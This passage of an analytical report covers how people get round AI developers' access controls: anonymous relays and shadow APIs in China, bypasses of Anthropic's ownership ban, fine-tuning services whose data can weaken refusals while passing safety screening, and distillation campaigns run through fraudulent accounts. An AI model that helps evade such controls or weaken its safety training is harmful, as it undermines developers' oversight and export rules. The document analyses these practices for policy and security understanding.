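Qian describes a large and fairly open market in China for transfer stations (overseas relays that hide who is sending a request), with public rankings of the stations by price and reliability. Customers include students, professors, hobbyists, programmers at technology companies, businesses that build the relayed model into their own products, and smaller resellers who buy in bulk. They pay in yuan through Alipay or WeChat.

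The usual price is about one yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens (the units of text that developers charge for), 70–90% below the official rate. Some of the discount comes from splitting flat-rate subscriptions and reselling unused allowances. Some also comes from accounts opened with stolen payment cards, though Qian could not establish how much.

Different groups usually supply the accounts, operate the relay and find customers. When a developer suspends an operator, the suppliers and customers remain, and Qian says a new relay can be running within hours. The American agencies say that companies buying access switch automatically to another route when one is blocked. According to ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*, the House Foreign Affairs Committee found that Chinese users kept their access through proxies and resellers after American laboratories tightened their controls.

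Transfer stations break the developers' terms and are generally illegal in China too, where a company must register an AI service and pass a security assessment before offering it. Small stations mostly escape punishment, but the risk rises as the business grows. This probably helps keep the market fragmented, which makes it harder for an American company to shut down.

If a relay delivers a genuine Claude answer, Claude produced it on servers that Anthropic or one of its cloud partners controls, and safeguards there can still block requests. Qian therefore goes too far in arguing that the relay operator, and not the developer, controls the model's processing for these users. But the developer no longer knows who is asking, which makes a ban much less effective. This seriously weakens a regional restriction, which depends entirely on who and where the user is. It matters less for a rule against,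 say, asking for help with a weapon, which a developer can partly enforce from the text alone.

### What relay customers receive

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether relays sell the models they advertise. It studied "shadow APIs", its term for services that use the operator's own credentials to sell indirect access in restricted regions without disclosing their route to the developer. The definition excludes OpenRouter and the big cloud marketplaces because their routes are public.

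The researchers, most of them at the CISPA security research centre in Germany, started with papers from two 2024 conferences. They found 92 projects whose published code called a language model's API, and 21 of these used a shadow API. They then searched for the same web addresses elsewhere and identified 17 services and 187 papers that relied on them. Fifteen of the services belonged to individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves. Four had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

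Between September and December 2025, researchers tested eight models on each of three popular services. Their main method was fingerprinting, which meant sending each service questions designed to expose differences between models and comparing the answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases (46%), the closest match was a different model from the one advertised. In another three, the advertised model was the closest match, but the answers were unusually far from the official ones. The researchers also tried the method on endpoints they had built, where they knew the true model. It was right 96% of the time, wrongly flagging 3% of the endpoints that served the advertised model and missing 5% of the substitutions.

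Two of the services sold GPT-5 but seemed to answer with GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight Chinese model. In four of the 11 mismatches, however, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the customer had asked for, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. That probably wouldn't save a dishonest operator money, so the 46% figure shouldn't be read as a rate of fraud.

A relay can also supply the right model and still give poor results. Google's official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% on questions from a medical licensing exam, while the versions from all three relays scored about 37%, even though their fingerprints matched Gemini 2.5 Flash every time. The researchers suspect that the relays saved money by reducing how much the model reasoned before answering. Qian cites this result as evidence of model swapping, but the fingerprints don't support that claim. Higher prices didn't predict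 better accuracy, although 24 cases is a small sample.

Zhang and colleagues don't extend these findings to the 14 services they didn't test, but relays may circumvent access rules less often than they appear to. Somebody who pays for a restricted American model and receives a small open one still has no access to the restricted model. The greater harm may be to research. In one set of tests with manipulative prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a harmfulness score of 0.90 through Google's API but about 0.67 through the relays. A safety researcher using a relay would have thought the model safer than it was.

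### From location rules to ownership rules

Anthropic's regional restriction originally depended on where a customer was located, so a Chinese company could comply by buying through a subsidiary in another country. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) replaced this test with one based on control. It bars any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of an unsupported region such as China, wherever the organisation operates. This includes organisations more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions.

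Anthropic's reason was that Chinese law can compel a company to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, and that a foreign subsidiary can't easily resist this pressure. It was also worried about distillation. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) relayed an executive's estimate that the ban on Chinese-owned companies would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The commercial terms still require customers to follow the supported-regions policy, and press reports from July 2026 describe the ban as still in force.

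An ownership rule should work well against a large company that buys in its own name, because corporate records usually show who owns its subsidiaries. It is less useful when the owners are private or hold their shares through several other companies. A business that is 40% Chinese-owned falls below the stated threshold, so Anthropic would need other evidence of control. Anthropic can also apply the rule only to the account holder. If a Chinese company's staff use a transfer station, they appear under somebody else's account, so searching company records will not reveal them.

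In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that several Chinese companies had got around Anthropic's ban on majority Chinese-owned customers. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* names the financial company Ant and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. It lists the alleged routes, which included overseas subsidiaries, Microsoft's Azure cloud and VPNs, which disguise a user's location. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services* had reported that the ban covered customers on third-party clouds. It therefore applied to Azure customers, but Microsoft, not Anthropic, had their details. Anthropic said it was improving its detection and closing accounts that broke the rule.

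OpenAI and Google confirmed that they supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026). The parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with alleged links to the Chinese military, but the sales were legal. *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (The News International, 2026) explains that American export controls covered particular organisations and places, and Singapore was not a restricted place.

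According to InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026), OpenAI defended serving Chinese-owned companies, saying it does so only where it can monitor compliance and detect distillation. In June it had cut off API users linked to Alibaba on suspicion of distillation and informed the American government. Google conceded that geographic restrictions alone are easy to get around, and Anthropic conceded that its stricter ban is hard to enforce.

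OpenAI could connect the suspicious requests to Alibaba partly because it had accepted Alibaba's affiliates as customers, but by the time it did, the affiliates may already have collected what they wanted. Anthropic's rule refuses such companies at the start, but those that turn to a relay become harder to identify. The public evidence doesn't show which policy lets more through.

A rule based on nationality is harder still to apply, because an email address and a payment card don't establish citizenship, and a wrapper product's API key reveals even less about the product's users. On 12 June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Fable 5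 returned worldwide on 1 July.

### When a provider cuts off a product company

Developers can cut off a known business customer almost at once, though they struggle to remove anonymous relay users. In June 2025, Anthropic gave the coding product Windsurf less than a week's notice before cutting off nearly all the direct access to Claude 3 models that Windsurf had been buying. Windsurf then asked users to supply their own Anthropic API keys, which let them keep using Claude inside Windsurf as Anthropic's customers.

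Two months later, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API under its restrictions on competitors. OpenAI had described its use as benchmarking and safety testing. Both decisions look commercial, and neither had much to do with preventing dangerous uses of Claude.

Under Anthropic's current standard terms, a business that depends on one model could lose its main product without having done anything wrong. Anthropic can end the contract without giving a reason, on 30 days' notice. It can suspend service sooner if serving the company would become materially more expensive. The company generally can't recover lost profits.

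This power to cut off access makes it easier to pass rules down the chain, because a product company that fears losing its supply will police its users. But the same fear gives the company a reason to support several developers' models, as OpenCode did after the January block. A threat from any one developer is much weaker once the company can switch suppliers in an afternoon. The power also doesn't deter operators of transfer stations, who expect to lose accounts and have planned for it.

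### Ordinary reasons for using an intermediary

The American agencies say aggregators remove user data to avoid detection, and for some customers that is the purpose. Removing the data also protects privacy. A lawyer or doctor may not want an AI company to have a named record of every question they have asked, and an intermediary that withholds their identity prevents this. They then have to trust the intermediary, which may be reasonable if it is an established company that publishes a privacy policy, but an anonymous relay is a poor choice because its operator's server handles every prompt and answer in full.

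Intermediaries also make it easier to compare models and switch between them, which should put pressure on prices. *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that transfer stations put this pressure even on Chinese developers. It lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at $7.50 per million output tokens through a reputable relay, and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 at $4.20. Parts of the post are speculative, but if those prices are typical, Chinese developers have to compete with a discounted version of a product that is officially unavailable in China.

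Without a relay, many people would have no access at all. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* describes academics and engineers in China who preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code. Zhang and colleagues do not treat using a shadow API as misconduct in itself, given the prices and regional bans researchers face. They suggest that developers reduce demand for shadow APIs through academic discounts and joint projects in which a co-author in a supported country runs the queries, as far as export rules allow.

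Traffic through a relay is weak evidence of distillation. SCSP, a US think tank that favours strong measures against distillation, accepts in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that a relay's presence doesn't prove every customer is distilling. A company accused of distillation may also want the model for everyday work. The agencies say that MiniMax, one of the Chinese laboratories they accuse, used Claude Code to write and analyse its internal software.

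A relay's customers may still contribute to distillation without knowing it. A programmer's session with a coding model is excellent training data because it contains the problem, the model's attempts and often a final answer that the programmer has checked. Some Chinese developers told Qian that relays profit mainly from selling logs of these sessions and offer cheap access to attract customers. Qian could not verify how common this is or who buys the logs, but found collections of Claude's reasoning with no clear source on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

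## Fine-tuning services

A fine-tuning service lets a customer change how a model behaves by supplying training examples. The provider still hosts the model and knows who the customer is. A transfer station, by contrast, hides the user's identity but leaves the developer's model unchanged.

### A fine-tuning job from start to finish

Suppose an insurance company wants a model that sorts customers' letters by type of claim. It first prepares examples, each pairing a letter with the correct label. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50, while Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500.

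The customer chooses a base model and uploads a file of training data. Some providers then screen the data. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes software that checks for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If it finds anything above a set severity, the fine-tuning job fails and the customer learns which categories caused the failure.

During training, the model predicts the answers in the examples, and software adjusts the weights to bring its predictions closer to the correct answers. Training takes minutes to hours, according to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*. The service saves a working copy of the model after each full pass through the data, so the customer can go back to an earlier version if the model starts memorising the examples instead of learning the task.

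Microsoft runs simulated conversations with the tuned model before the customer can use it, and checks the answers for the same kinds of harm, using thresholds the customer can't change. OpenAI tests the tuned model in 13 categories, including threats, advice on illegal acts and sexual content involving minors, and blocks it if too many answers in any category fail. All 13 categories concern harmful content, and none measures whether the training has made the model more capable at something dangerous.

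A model that passes gets its own name, and the insurer's software sends requests to it through the API as it would to any other model. Microsoft charges by the hour for hosting, even if nobody uses the model. It removes a deployment after 15 idle days but keeps the tuned model, so the customer can deploy the model again.

Reinforcement fine-tuning works without example answers. As Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains, the customer supplies prompts and a "grader" that scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A grader is probably harder to screen than example answers, because the provider has to work out what its scoring rule will encourage.

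### Low-rank adaptation

Microsoft uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Retraining every weight for every customer would be expensive, and the provider would have to store a complete copy of the model for each one.

A model stores most of its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. If W is one of these, LoRA replaces it with

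W′ = W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. Their product has the same dimensions as W, so it can change every entry, but training adjusts only the numbers in B and A.

For a matrix with three rows and three columns, B could be the column (1, 2, 0) and A the row (3, 0, 1). Multiplying them gives the rows (3, 0, 1), (6, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 0), which is nine entries from six numbers. Every row is a multiple of A, so the update has rank 1 and can make only one kind of change. With more columns in B and more rows in A, the update can have a higher rank and be more varied.

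The saving is much larger in a real model. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 16, B and A have 65,536 entries each, about 131,000 in total, or 0.8% of the original. For a square matrix with n rows and an update of rank r, the fraction is 2r/n.

In LoRA, only the change to the original matrix is low-rank, so the customer gets the whole original model plus an adjustment rather than a reduced copy. Microsoft's guide is slightly wrong to describe LoRA as approximating the original matrix with a lower-rank one.

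LoRA also lets a provider serve many customers at once with little extra computation. For an input x, the provider can compute Wx + B(Ax), keeping one copy of W for everybody and adding each customer's own B and A. The extra term needs 0.8% as many multiplications as Wx. Google similarly tunes Gemini through small added components called adapters. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* lists the price of using a tuned model as 1.5 times that of the base model, a far larger increase than the added computation alone would suggest.

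### Changing a model without holding its weights

The model's original weights (W) and the low-rank update learned in fine-tuning (BA) both stay on the provider's servers, so the developer complies with an API-only rule no matter how many examples a customer trains on. Google Cloud allowed up to ten million text examples for Gemini 2.5.

A fine-tuning customer can change the model within the provider's limits but, unlike someone with the weights, can't run it unobserved, study its internal workings or copy it. Fine-tuning can nonetheless affect the model's refusals, because they also come from training and the customer's examples adjust the same network. Published studies, the earliest from before 2025, found that fine-tuning can weaken refusals, and Microsoft (2026) still warns that safety training can be more fragile than teams assume once someone adapts a model.

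*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) lists the usual defences as filtering the training data, testing the fine-tuned model and moderating its answers in use. It warns that a customer who means harm can submit data that looks harmless and can end up with a model that passes the tests. Moderation should be the hardest of these defences for a customer to weaken through training, because the filter is a separate program that the training doesn't change.

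Screening also obstructs honest customers. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, a Microsoft forum post, Ayala (2025) asked about a classifier whose training data the service had rejected as violent. The classifier needed the flagged examples. Microsoft had already approved the organisation to modify the content filters on its deployed models, but the training checks have fixed thresholds that don't depend on those filters.

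In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reported that a model had failed the safety tests after training on a dataset that had previously passed with the same settings. The dataset taught the model to plan data analysis. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent the problem from recurring. Until then, the customer had no usable model and no obvious way to fix the data.

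### Which models customers can tune in late 2026

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't appear to offer public fine-tuning for their strongest current models.

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. It barred new organisations on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July it barred those that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers won't be able to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. OpenAI's notice gives no reason for the closure. It covers only the self-serve platform, so OpenAI may still make private arrangements with selected customers.

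The models on the platform are also old. OpenAI's guide lists only the GPT-4.1 family, from April 2025, for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Deprecations* scheduled tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest of the family, and of the reasoning model o4-mini for removal in October 2026. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini will shut down on 14 January 2027, along with their tuned versions. A customer who trains a model just before the deadline will have little more than a week to use it, unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity.

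Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own servers and has kept more of them open to tuning than OpenAI has. It offers invitation-only reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5, an August 2025 model that OpenAI plans to retire from its own API on 11 December 2026. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a post on Microsoft's blog, davevoutila (2026) said that current customers could continue to tune those two models and that hundreds of customers had used tuned versions. Microsoft had already promised to support tuned models after their base models retire. A customer's tuned version of an OpenAI model may therefore keep running at Microsoft after OpenAI stops offering the original.

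Google gives customers more access to fine-tuning. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) announced general availability of supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November. Google also released three Gemini 4 models to customers that month, but didn't mention tuning for any of them in its announcements. Google's instructions for creating a tuning job include an optional evaluation but no safety screening, although Google may screen jobs without mentioning it there.

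Anthropic's models are the least open to tuning. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists only one of them, Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024. Amazon allows more tuning of its own Nova models. VentureBeat reports that Reddit made a content moderation model with Nova Forge, a service for building a customer's data into Nova models.

Providers may withhold their strongest models from fine-tuning because of safety or cost. Newer models may also follow written instructions well enough that fewer customers need to train them.

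### Open-weight models on other companies' servers

Cloud companies also fine-tune models with published weights. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) lists several Chinese Qwen models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI tests tuned versions of GPT-4.1 on its own platform, but it cannot test versions of gpt-oss trained on AWS.

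Another model on the list is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. Meta trained the original Llama model, DeepSeek trained it further on answers from its own R1 model, and an AWS customer can train it again. Neither Meta nor DeepSeek has to approve the job or know about it.

The customer may also be able to change more of the model. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes a choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights.

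The cloud company can still screen the data and test the result, but it may leave some of the testing to its customers. Microsoft has not evaluated the open models it offers from Hugging Face or Fireworks AI, and advises customers to do their own safety evaluations. When Microsoft hosts models as a serverless API, it doesn't share prompts or answers with the model's developer. This protects business customers' privacy but also prevents the developer from seeing whether anyone is breaking its licence.

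A developer has less control over fine-tuning when its closed model runs on a partner's cloud than on its own platform, but more than it has with an open-weight model. Microsoft says its Azure OpenAI Service has no runtime connection to the model providers, so OpenAI depends on Microsoft to screen tuning jobs there. But OpenAI chose Microsoft as a host and can negotiate terms with it, whereas any company can download the open-weight gpt-oss and offer a fine-tuning service.

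| Where the customer tunes the model | Who can screen the job | Can the customer take the tuned weights away? | Can the original developer shut the tuned model down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model on the developer's platform | The developer | No | Yes |
| Closed model on a partner's cloud | The cloud company | No | Only through its agreement with the cloud company |
| Open-weight model on a cloud | The cloud company | Depends on the service | No |
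| Open-weight model on the customer's own machines | Nobody outside the customer | The customer already has them | No |

If a cloud company refuses to fine-tune an open-weight model, the customer can still take the weights to another host or buy hardware to train it, although some laws place duties on companies that heavily modify a model.

### Distillation inside a provider's platform

Some providers encourage customers to distil the provider's large models into smaller ones, as long as the smaller model stays on the platform. In OpenAI's version, the customer collects answers from a large model such as GPT-4.1, selects the good ones and uses them to fine-tune GPT-4.1 mini. For the insurance company, this could produce a small, cheap model that sorts letters about as well as the large one.

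The training resembles the unauthorised distillation that developers try to prevent, but the student model goes through the same safety tests as any other fine-tuned model, and the provider can suspend it.

Microsoft promoted GPT-4.1 nano as "ideal for distillation" in 2025. Google Cloud opened early access to a Gemini Distillation Service on 8 May 2026, the day after OpenAI announced the end of its fine-tuning platform. Google also offers distillation into open models such as Llama 3.1. If a customer can take the resulting model's weights away, Google can then control the model only through its contract with the customer.

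OpenAI's terms make an exception for training inside its own service, but the exception will be much less useful once the service stops accepting new jobs. Customers who want a cheap specialised student model will then have to build it elsewhere. Some will probably choose open-weight models, which OpenAI cannot test or switch off.

### How much of structured access survives

Structured access combines limits on use with protection against modification. The limits on use still work well when customers tune a model on the developer's own platform. The developer knows who the customer is and can monitor requests to the tuned model, filter its answers and withdraw it. For example, OpenAI will shut down every tuned GPT-4.1 model on its platform on the same day in January.

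The protection against modification is weaker because it depends on how well the developer screens each job. Safety tests on the original model are poor evidence about a version a customer has fine-tuned, so the developer needs to test every version before serving it. An output filter gives some protection when those tests miss a problem. A provider that also lets the customer relax the filter, as Microsoft does for approved organisations, has to rely much more on monitoring and on the customer's honesty.

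Keeping the strongest models out of fine-tuning services avoids most of this risk, but it takes away some of the deeper access that Shevlane wanted outside researchers to have. A researcher who wants to study how further training changes a leading model now needs a private arrangement with its developer. The alternative is to experiment on an open-weight model, but the results may not apply to the closed model.

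## Distillation through a hosted model

A company that distils a hosted model instead of fine-tuning it gets its own model, which the provider doesn't control. American officials say Chinese developers have done this on a huge scale, but researchers disagree about how much it has helped them.

### Training on text and training on probabilities

A language model generates one token at a time. At each position it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one, usually at random, weighted by those probabilities. A student model can learn either from the tokens the teacher picked or from the full set of probabilities.

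To train on text, a developer shows the student a prompt x and the teacher's answer, then adjusts the student's weights to make this sum as small as possible:

−Σₜ log p_S(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the t-th token of the teacher's answer, and p_S is the probability the student assigns to that token given the prompt and the earlier tokens. A token adds nothing to the sum if this probability is 1, and adds more the lower the probability is. Fine-tuning services make the same calculation with the examples their customers supply.

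To train on probabilities, the developer compares the two models' entire predictions at each position and minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

D(p_T ‖ p_S) = Σᵥ p_T(v) log [p_T(v) / p_S(v)]

The sum covers every token v in the vocabulary, and p_T is the teacher's probability. The result is zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly.

Suppose the teacher's next word is "so" with probability 60%, "therefore" with 30% and "hence" with 10%, while the student gives them 20%, 50% and 30%. If the teacher writes "so", the penalty is −log 0.2, or about 1.61, and training makes "so" more likely at the expense of the other two. The developer can't tell from the text that the teacher gave "therefore" three times the probability of "hence". With the full probabilities, the divergence is about 0.40, and training moves the student's probabilities for all three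 words towards the teacher's at once. Over many samples, training on text would teach the student the same probabilities, because the teacher would write "so" 60% of the time, but it needs far more data.

Most APIs allow only the text method because they return the chosen tokens and little else. Some also list the probabilities of a few likely tokens, but a vocabulary can contain more than 100,000. The two models may also divide text into tokens differently, so their probabilities don't line up. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, therefore prefers to call the practice "synthetic data" in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

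*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, describes developers using a stronger model to remove errors from their training data and to grade a weaker model's work. Companies and governments tend to count these uses as distillation, as well as training on the stronger model's answers.

### The price of a training set

Suppose a developer collects one million exchanges with a hosted model, each with 5,000 tokens of output, at $25 per million output tokens. The five billion output tokens would cost $125,000. Prompts cost extra, and in programming work, where the model has to read long files, they could cost more than the output.

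Five billion tokens is a useful amount for distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that about four billion are enough to distil R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. CNAS cites another Epoch estimate that all the examples in R1's own supervised fine-tuning came to 6.4 billion tokens. Lambert's team used 20 billion for its Olmo 3 model.

Many buyers could pay less than $125,000, because the grey-market discounts of 70–90% that Qian reported would cut the bill to between $12,500 and $37,500. DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for its open-weight V4-Pro in April, according to Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). The same amount of text from that model would cost $17,400, and buyers would not need a false account.

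Training budgets are much larger than $125,000. CNAS puts the cost of a leading training run at hundreds of millions of dollars, and $125,000 is about 0.06% of $200 million. It is about 2% of the $5.6 million that DeepSeek published as the training cost of V3, the model on which it built R1.

The NSA, CISA and FBI call the $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data that DeepSeek obtained by distillation. The API fees for that data would be small, since even 6.4 billion tokens at $25 per million come to $160,000, or 3% of the published figure. The agencies' criticism is stronger if they mean the cost of the research that produced the teacher models, which DeepSeek didn't have to fund.

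Larger campaigns cost more, but still much less than a leading training run. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax, two of the companies Anthropic accused in February, had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. If these were all output tokens, they would cost $3.75 million to $10 million at $25 per million.

For a Chinese developer, spending this money also makes up for a shortage of chips, because the teacher model runs on American servers. Access to a hosted model can therefore weaken export controls on chips even if no chips are exported. Lambert considers it far easier to get access to a banned API than to smuggle in tens of thousands of processors and set them up. In *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was that a team can keep a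 good answer from one expensive query and train on it as often as it likes.

Good prompts may be a bigger obstacle than money. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today* that they are often the hardest thing to get, especially ones that come with a carefully built environment in which a model can attempt the task.

### What a student learns from its teacher

The early imitators were mostly academics. Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, both from 2023, were trained on text generated by OpenAI's GPT models. Such models cost little to make and sounded a lot like ChatGPT. But in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, published later that year, researchers at Berkeley found that imitation models copied ChatGPT's style much better than its knowledge, and hardly improved at tasks their training examples didn't cover.

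The results with R1 were more encouraging for distillers. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train several smaller models, including four based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Epoch AI compares their scores on two sets of competition mathematics problems, AIME and the easier MATH, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
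| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student kept about 91% of R1's AIME score, though it is much smaller than R1, which uses 37 billion weights for each token and stores many more. The smallest student kept 86% of R1's MATH score but only 36% of its AIME score. It scored 34% on GPQA, where random guessing among the four options would get about 25%. The MATH score alone would therefore greatly overstate how much of R1's ability the smallest student kept.

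These figures are close to a best case, because DeepSeek was distilling its own model and could use R1's full reasoning. An outsider usually has to trick an American model into revealing its reasoning or train on the final answers alone.

Epoch AI also estimated how much compute distillation saves. To match the R1 students' scores, an ordinary model would need several times more pre-training compute for GPQA and at least hundreds of times more for MATH. Because these estimates differ so much, Epoch AI is wary of relying on a single benchmark. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size across several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of how it was trained. Users preferred OpenAI's GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini, which Epoch AI treats as a distilled version of it, only about 56% of the time, though the mini models are worse at recalling facts.

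From this patchy evidence, Epoch AI concludes that distillation could cut the computing power a developer needs several-fold. It doubts the saving reaches ten-fold, which matters because Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.AI) combined.

Fudan University points out that a student model can't copy its teacher's internal architecture or the engineering that makes it cheap to run, because neither appears in the text the teacher produces. In written testimony for a House committee hearing in April, Chan described Chinese laboratories' own work on this kind of efficiency. Moonshot, for example, built a version of its Kimi K2 model that stores its weights in a very compact number format.

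Collecting answers from the best available model doesn't guarantee a good student model. Lambert reports that a teacher's outputs sometimes make a student worse for no obvious reason, and that the best teacher is often a smaller model that people wouldn't expect. The teacher's name, however, transfers easily. Lambert thinks some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude because they trained on Claude's reasoning text, where the name comes up regularly.

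### Reinforcement learning after distillation

Developers now get much of a leading model's ability from reinforcement learning on problems that software can check, such as programming tasks with tests. This training has to score the model's own answers. Beren (2026), a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, explains in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that another model's answers don't work because they aren't what the model being trained would have tried.

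Distillation helps a model start learning to solve problems it almost never gets right. If a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 10,000 tries, it has less than a 1% chance of even one success in 64 attempts, so it has almost nothing to learn from. If distilled examples raise its success rate to one in 20, that chance becomes 96%.

Beren thinks a developer could manage without distillation. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, with no examples of reasoning to imitate. This worked, though it was less efficient and the model was a little odd. In Beren's view, the harder problems are creating a wide range of tasks and checking the answers reliably, and a laboratory has to solve these itself.

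The accusers describe distillation that helps with these problems. Anthropic says some laboratories used Claude to generate tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning, and that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers. CNAS argues that a strong grader becomes more valuable as tasks get harder. Software can easily check a sum, but judging whether a model has converted a large program into another language without breaking anything requires a capable grader.

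Lambert accepts that Anthropic saw this happening but doubts that it helped much, because Anthropic counted only about 150,000 exchanges from DeepSeek and a leading model is too expensive to use as a grader throughout a long training run. This argument is persuasive for DeepSeek but less so for companies that allegedly had millions of exchanges, since nobody outside them knows how many were used for grading or writing tasks.

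### The alleged campaigns

Anthropic has published the most detailed counts. The table combines the company's February figures with the Alibaba figures it gave two senators in a letter dated 10 June.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it allegedly wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe versions of sensitive queries |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, vision, software agents that use tools and operate computers |
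| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use |
| Operators affiliated with Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Reasoning by agents, software engineering, long tasks |

The first three companies allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total. The Alibaba traffic came from almost 25,000 more fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

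Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. In February, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, Just Security reports.

By September, Anthropic had found further campaigns by seven laboratories in China. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes two methods that don't require a laboratory to write any prompts. Some laboratories bought records of other people's conversations from resellers. Others secretly forwarded their own users' requests to Claude and kept the answers for training. Anthropic saw no attempts to distill Mythos 5, which it hasn't offered to the general public.

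The NSA, CISA and FBI published their joint advisory the same month. They named StepFun and Z.AI as well as the four companies in the table, and said the six had taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They also claimed that the Chinese government was probably aware of this.

In November, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translating them with another OpenAI model and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model. Alibaba researchers wrote in 2025 that they had trained smaller Qwen models on material from GPT-4 and GPT-4o. These documents are good evidence that Chinese developers distil American models,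 because the researchers are describing their own work. However, the projects are tiny compared with what Anthropic alleges.

### Problems with the counts and the dates

Anthropic could see the traffic, and some of its attributions are specific. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched metadata from Moonshot's requests with the public profiles of senior staff. It also has commercial reasons to accuse these competitors, and it uses the campaigns to argue for export controls. SCSP, which is sympathetic to Anthropic's case, notes that nobody has independently verified the counts.

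The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of distillation. Anthropic says one proxy network mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests to avoid detection, but doesn't explain how it separated the two in its totals. A company may collect answers and never train a model on them.

If the three companies had split the tokens equally, each share would be about 8 to 21 times as large as R1's fine-tuning data, based on Lambert's estimate and the 6.4 billion figure. CNAS is among those who have made the figures sound more dramatic, saying that each share would be larger by "orders of magnitude". The split was far from equal, and DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would contain only 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning data.

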